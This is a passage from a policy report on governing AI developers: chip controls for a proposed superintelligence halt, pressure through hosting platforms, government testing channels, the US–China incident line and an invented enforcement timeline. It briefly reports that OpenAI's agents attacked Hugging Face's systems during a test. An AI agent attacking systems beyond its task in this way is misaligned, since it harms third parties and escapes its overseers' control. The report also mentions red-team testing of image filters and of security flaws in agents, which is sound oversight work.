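Governments can apply the same idea on a much larger scale by controlling what developers need instead of negotiating with each of them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Critics object that countries outside the agreement would keep developing it. The team replies that a coalition can sustain the agreement without those countries if it controls the chips developers need.

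Its case rests on how few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the smallest features. Three Korean and American companies dominate the specialised memory. If China and the countries that host these companies joined, outsiders could not build a competitive supply of chips. Members would gather their own chips in monitored clusters, which would also prevent outsiders from renting them for forbidden work.

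The agreement would forbid members' citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere. It would give countries that joined access to the coalition's computing power and impose import bans on AI services from those that stayed out. Any project that still moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

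The team concedes that researchers might move to countries outside the agreement and that companies there could undercut those that comply. It also concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though it expects this would take a country with little computing power many years. Countries with very large numbers of advanced chips must join, it says, so the agreement could work without most countries but would need both the United States and China.

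By a rough calculation, gains in efficiency could put a model as capable as Grok 4 within reach of a large volunteer computing network in about three years. This assumes that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, which is close to past estimates for language models. Epoch AI calculates that a network as large as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Grok 4 took about 25 times as many. Spreading the work over 10,000 machines might require six times as much computing for the same result, by Epoch AI's extrapolation, which would extend the estimate to about four and a half years. Grok 4 is far from superintelligent, and a ban on research would slow the gains in efficiency. But a limit on computing would still have to fall every year to keep restricting the same level of ability,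 and the proposal lets the coalition lower it.

Existing chips are a bigger problem at first. Epoch AI put the world's stock in late 2025 at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip of 2023. If 1% of them escaped registration, those 157,000 chips, running at 30% of their rated speed, could match Grok 4's training in about four months. They would need about 200 megawatts of power if kept in one place, which is hard to hide. They would be harder to find if scattered among many owners, but training on them would be much slower. The team expects unregistered chips to wear out or become obsolete. Wear would reduce the stock, but an obsolete chip can still do as much dangerous work as when it was new, and more if algorithms improve.

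The agreement would have the least effect on model weights that developers have already published. As the team notes, outsiders without many chips would struggle to run the largest models cheaply. But smaller models fit on a single server, so an agreement on superintelligence could fully succeed without shutting down any nudify services.

### Who can still serve as a contact?

People who can't take responsibility for every copy of a model may still be able to fix the data used to train it. In December 2023 Stanford researchers found links to suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. LAION, the German non-profit that maintains the dataset, withdrew it, then worked with child protection groups and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Older copies and the models trained on them remained in use, but new projects could use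 the safer version.

Governments can also act through the platforms that host models. In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator warned that Australians were misusing some of the models there. The new terms require account holders to take steps to reduce such misuse. Hugging Face can't make promises for anonymous uploaders, but it can set conditions for keeping an account. The regulator had also warned a British company behind three nudify services, and the company then withdrew them from Australia.

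Pressure on intermediaries can harm developers who have done nothing wrong. When OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. It restored the code the next month, after the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy and discuss it. A payment firm may likewise stop serving a small site because the business isn't worth the legal risk, and everyone who sells lawful work there then loses income.

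A model that refuses nothing also has lawful uses, including defending computer systems, as Hugging Face found when closed models blocked its requests during the 2026 attack. Officials would do less damage if they asked hosts to remove models built to depict real people or abused children, rather than every model that refuses nothing. They could also ask hosts to tell developers why a model was removed and to let them appeal, which matters most to hobbyists who have no lawyer.

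## How can a government keep a channel open and still enforce the law?

Governments already talk regularly to some AI developers, mostly large Western companies that were willing to talk anyway. The table lists the main channels as of late 2026.

| Channel | Who takes part | What passes through it | If someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); large Western developers | Early access to models; test results | No legal penalty |
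| US framework under the order of 2 June | American security agencies; developers that volunteer | Up to 30 days' access to a model | No penalty in the order |
| White House accord of 29 September | President Trump and six American companies | Promises about controls and audits | No legal penalty |
| Unofficial expert dialogues | Scientists, former officials and some company staff | Ideas and joint statements | Nothing |
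| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Senior officials of both governments | Warnings of serious incidents; views on risk | No stated consequence |

None of these gives officials a way to reach a developer that doesn't want contact. A regulator dealing with such a developer would have to build its own channel, though it could borrow from these.

### Channels with American companies

The British government secured early access to models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for what is now the AI Security Institute, according to Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements in August 2024 with the American institute that became CAISI. Companies get free expert testing in return. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its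 user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI can test DeepSeek's models without an agreement, but only after DeepSeek releases the weights.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created another way for the government to get early access to models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that a developer can volunteer a model for evaluation. If the model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, the developer gives the government up to 30 days with it before other "trusted partners" get access. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. The government helps choose those partners, but the order gives no criteria, so officials could use early access to reward companies they like. An official confirmed that the framework was complete in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

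Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft of the order in May, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it. Both versions expressly rule out any mandatory licence or advance approval. The order does, however, direct the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

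Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers: each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor, and appoints a board committee to receive the reports. None of these layers involves sending findings to the government. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor, so two companies could pass very different audits.

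Meta signed this accord after refusing to sign the EU code, perhaps because the accord adds no legal duties, though it might still lead to some. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Unofficial dialogues can include developers that official channels don't reach. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Western and Chinese scientists together since 2023. In March 2024, participants in Beijing agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Zhipu's chief executive signed ten months before the United States put his company on the Entity List. These meetings can't bind a company or a government, but they can give foreign experts personal contacts at a lab before any dispute begins.

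### The US–China channel and the Shenzhen summit

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal AI dialogue that would include an "incident line". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as AI agents that nobody can control and non-state hackers. The two presidents announced the dialogue and the incident line at their Washington summit later that month. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House has not defined an incident.

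A definition of reportable events would help in a case like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have suspected an American government operation. An early call explaining the accident could prevent retaliation, but officials in Washington would need to know that this was an event they had agreed to report.

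The American government has said different things about how much it will share with China. In September, Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Officials could reconcile these statements by sharing safety tests and keeping training methods secret, although a developer can also use a good test to learn what its model still can't do.

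The Shenzhen summit of 19 November added little in writing. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes the agreement Bessent described.

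Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI. As of late November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

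The timing of the summit is more encouraging, because it shows that the two governments can discuss AI safety during a dispute over chips, at least when their presidents already have a meeting planned. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

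### Rules for running a channel

Developers will say little about their mistakes to the officials who decide on fines, and officials who depend on a friendly relationship may hesitate to fine anyone. Assigning contact and enforcement to separate staff can reduce both problems. American pilots, for example, report their safety mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. However, two teams may give a developer conflicting messages, as the Pentagon did when it kept negotiating with Anthropic after designating it. One senior official should therefore approve every demand and offer.

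Contact can weaken a later court case, as the Pentagon's emails to Anthropic did. A developer may also claim that officials knew about its product and accepted it. Officials can reduce this risk by stating in writing at the start that meetings don't approve any product, suspend any duty or settle any past breach. A developer might then keep quiet for fear of incriminating itself. A narrow exception for accidents that a developer reports quickly and fixes, like the one for pilots, would help.

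Each demand should state what the developer must do or stop doing, the deadline, and how officials will test compliance. In the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, for example, government and industry had no shared standard for when a way around a model's safeguards is serious enough for officials to act. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites a source who said such a standard might have prevented the export controls. A developer may do only the minimum needed to pass the test, so officials should also state the demand's purpose and keep the right to set a better test later.

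Somebody other than the developer has to run the test, or the government may end up relying on a letter, as Indonesia did with Grok. Testing takes money, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the administration's AI plan, against a current budget of $15 million, according to Axios. Developers also worry that testers will leak their secrets, but they can have testers work on the company's machines and take away only the results.

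If officials publish the demands and the outcome, rivals can see that a defiant company didn't get a secret favour. A written record also makes it harder for either side to claim later that it agreed to something else, which is a risk with the unwritten understanding from Shenzhen. Officials can hold back the details of security flaws until the developer has fixed them.

A restriction should also state what a company must do to get it lifted. A company can't always remedy every objection; DeepSeek, for example, can't change Chinese law. In such cases, officials should say which objections the company can't remedy and offer terms for a narrower restriction. An American agency could exempt copies of DeepSeek's models that run on American servers and pass a security test.

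Governments often cut contact during disputes, when they most need a line for urgent incidents. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An incident line is more likely to survive if duty officers run it, test it regularly and use it for nothing else. China's request to use the AI dialogue after the DeepSeek order was reasonable, but if officials raised trade complaints on the incident line, either side could stop answering in protest. A regulator can run a similar line with a developer it has restricted, as long as calls aren't about the restriction.

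### Exemptions for safety contact

Sanctions on armed groups have long interfered with aid to people living under those groups, partly because banks refuse lawful payments that might get them into trouble. In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid and other support for basic human needs from UN asset freezes. The exemption covers UN bodies, other international organisations, and many aid groups and their partners. These organisations don't need permission each time, but they must make reasonable efforts to keep the benefits from going to those under sanctions. Arms embargoes and travel bans still apply.

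That month, the US Treasury issued matching licences, some of which also allow peacebuilding work. The licences don't override the criminal ban on material support for terrorist organisations, so a mediator could have permission under one law and still face prosecution under another. Anyone writing an exemption for AI should check that it covers every law that could apply.

An AI exemption could let government institutes, universities and approved testers do the following with a restricted developer:

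- exchange warnings of incidents and reports of security flaws;
- discuss safety tests and their results;
- buy ordinary access to a model in order to test it;
- hold meetings and pay for travel to them.

The channel would not cover chips, model weights, training methods or commercial consulting. Some safety information is itself dangerous, such as the exact questions that got a model to help with a biological weapon. Testers could give the developer a score and a general description, and share the questions only through governments.

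A few test results save a large company very little money, and they could protect people far beyond its customers. Still, a safer model is easier to sell, and a critic might argue, as Chief Justice Roberts did about terrorist groups, that any help frees up money for other purposes. The testers could limit the remaining risk by keeping records and reporting each year on what they shared.

For now the exemption would matter mainly for developers on the Entity List. It would become essential if Washington imposed blocking sanctions.

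### An invented case over 120 days

Suppose a foreign company offers a chatbot that also makes pictures. A regulator wants the company to report serious incidents within 72 hours, stop the chatbot from making sexualised pictures of real people, and show officials its cyber test results before releasing its next model.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator sends the three demands, their legal basis and a statement that contact gives no immunity. The company has 21 days to reply. |
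| 21 | The company has not replied. The regulator warns it of a restriction. |
| 30 | The regulator bars new downloads and new paid subscriptions for 90 days and publishes the terms for lifting the ban. |
| 41 | The company names a local agent, who meets the contact team. |
| 63 | Hackers break into the company's servers. The agent reports it on the incident line within 20 hours, which meets the first demand. |
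| 70 | Outside testers make 1,000 attempts to get forbidden pictures and succeed 84 times. The limit is three. |
| 95 | After the company changes its filters, the testers make 1,000 new attempts and succeed three times. This meets the second demand. |
| 104 | The company refuses to show its cyber test results, even on its own premises, because it considers them trade secrets. |
| 120 | The regulator allows new subscriptions, renews the ban on downloads for 90 days and publishes its reasons. |

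The regulator set the limit at three successes in 1,000 attempts because it wanted to be confident that fewer than 1% would succeed. With three successes, the true rate is very probably below 0.9%. With six, the observed rate would still be below 1%, at 0.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%.

The regulator also has to decide which part of the restriction to lift first. Suppose the ban on downloads costs the company €4 million a year and the ban on subscriptions €2 million. Meeting the first two demands costs it €1.5 million a year, and meeting the third would cost €3 million. If the regulator allowed downloads on day 120, the company would refuse the third demand, because meeting it would regain only €2 million. If the regulator allowed subscriptions instead, the €2 million regained would cover the cost of the first two demands, and the €4 million still at stake would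 give the company a reason to meet the third.

If the third demand cost €5 million, the company would refuse it in either case. But if the regulator insisted on all three demands before lifting anything, the company would have to spend €6.5 million to save €6 million, and it might meet none of them. Regulators rarely know these costs, so it is usually safer to lift the less valuable part of a restriction first.

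The example assumes a hosted service. The restriction would do much less if the company published its weights.

### Legal protection for developers that join

Some developers might join a scheme in return for protection from lawsuits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (private claims for harm) when customers misuse their models, but other laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would still apply. Several private bodies would compete, so that governments could see which methods work.

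This might attract a holdout that distrusts government regulators but has American assets a court could reach. It offers little to a developer that no plaintiff can find or collect from. Developers of open models may want the protection most, but they would also find it hardest to qualify because, as Ball notes, they often can't monitor how people use their models.

Competing certifiers may lower their standards to win customers. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government would oversee the certifiers and could compare their work by retesting a sample of certified models. A more basic objection is that people harmed by misuse could lose their best chance of compensation, because the person who misused the model may be poor or impossible to identify. A government could address this by making members pay into a compensation fund, though this would make joining less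 attractive.

Protection should also start only when a developer joins. Otherwise a company could ignore safety for years and sign up when the lawsuits arrive.

### Pressure without legal process

Officials can also pressure companies through informal threats. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, warns that governments can "jawbone" AI companies into changing their models by threatening regulation or the loss of benefits. The company may give in without anyone outside knowing, and a court has no order to review.

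The American system of 2026 is open to this criticism. The June order forbids compulsory approval, but Axios describes a process that has included threats of export controls and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagree. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the talks productive. They may have been, but OpenAI had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's models and had good reason to call them productive either way.

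American law sets some limits on how officials can pressure companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook violations by the insurer Lloyd's if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing someone else's speech. Because the ruling protects speech, it might not help a developer that officials pressed to delay a model over its cyber capabilities. Foreign developers outside the United States would have even less protection.

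Officials can make a request less coercive by putting it in writing and stating whether the law requires the company to comply. If it doesn't, they should not penalize the company just for refusing. The EU also pressures companies by warning that those outside its code may receive more requests for information, but the Commission announced this publicly, and companies can challenge a formal request in court.

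A government could allow emergency orders that take effect at once and expire after two weeks unless renewed, with written reasons due from officials within three days. This would address the objection, raised by supporters of informal pressure, that formal procedures are too slow when a dangerous model could spread within days. Under such a rule, Commerce could have acted just as quickly against Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it would have had to tell the company what was wrong by 15 June.
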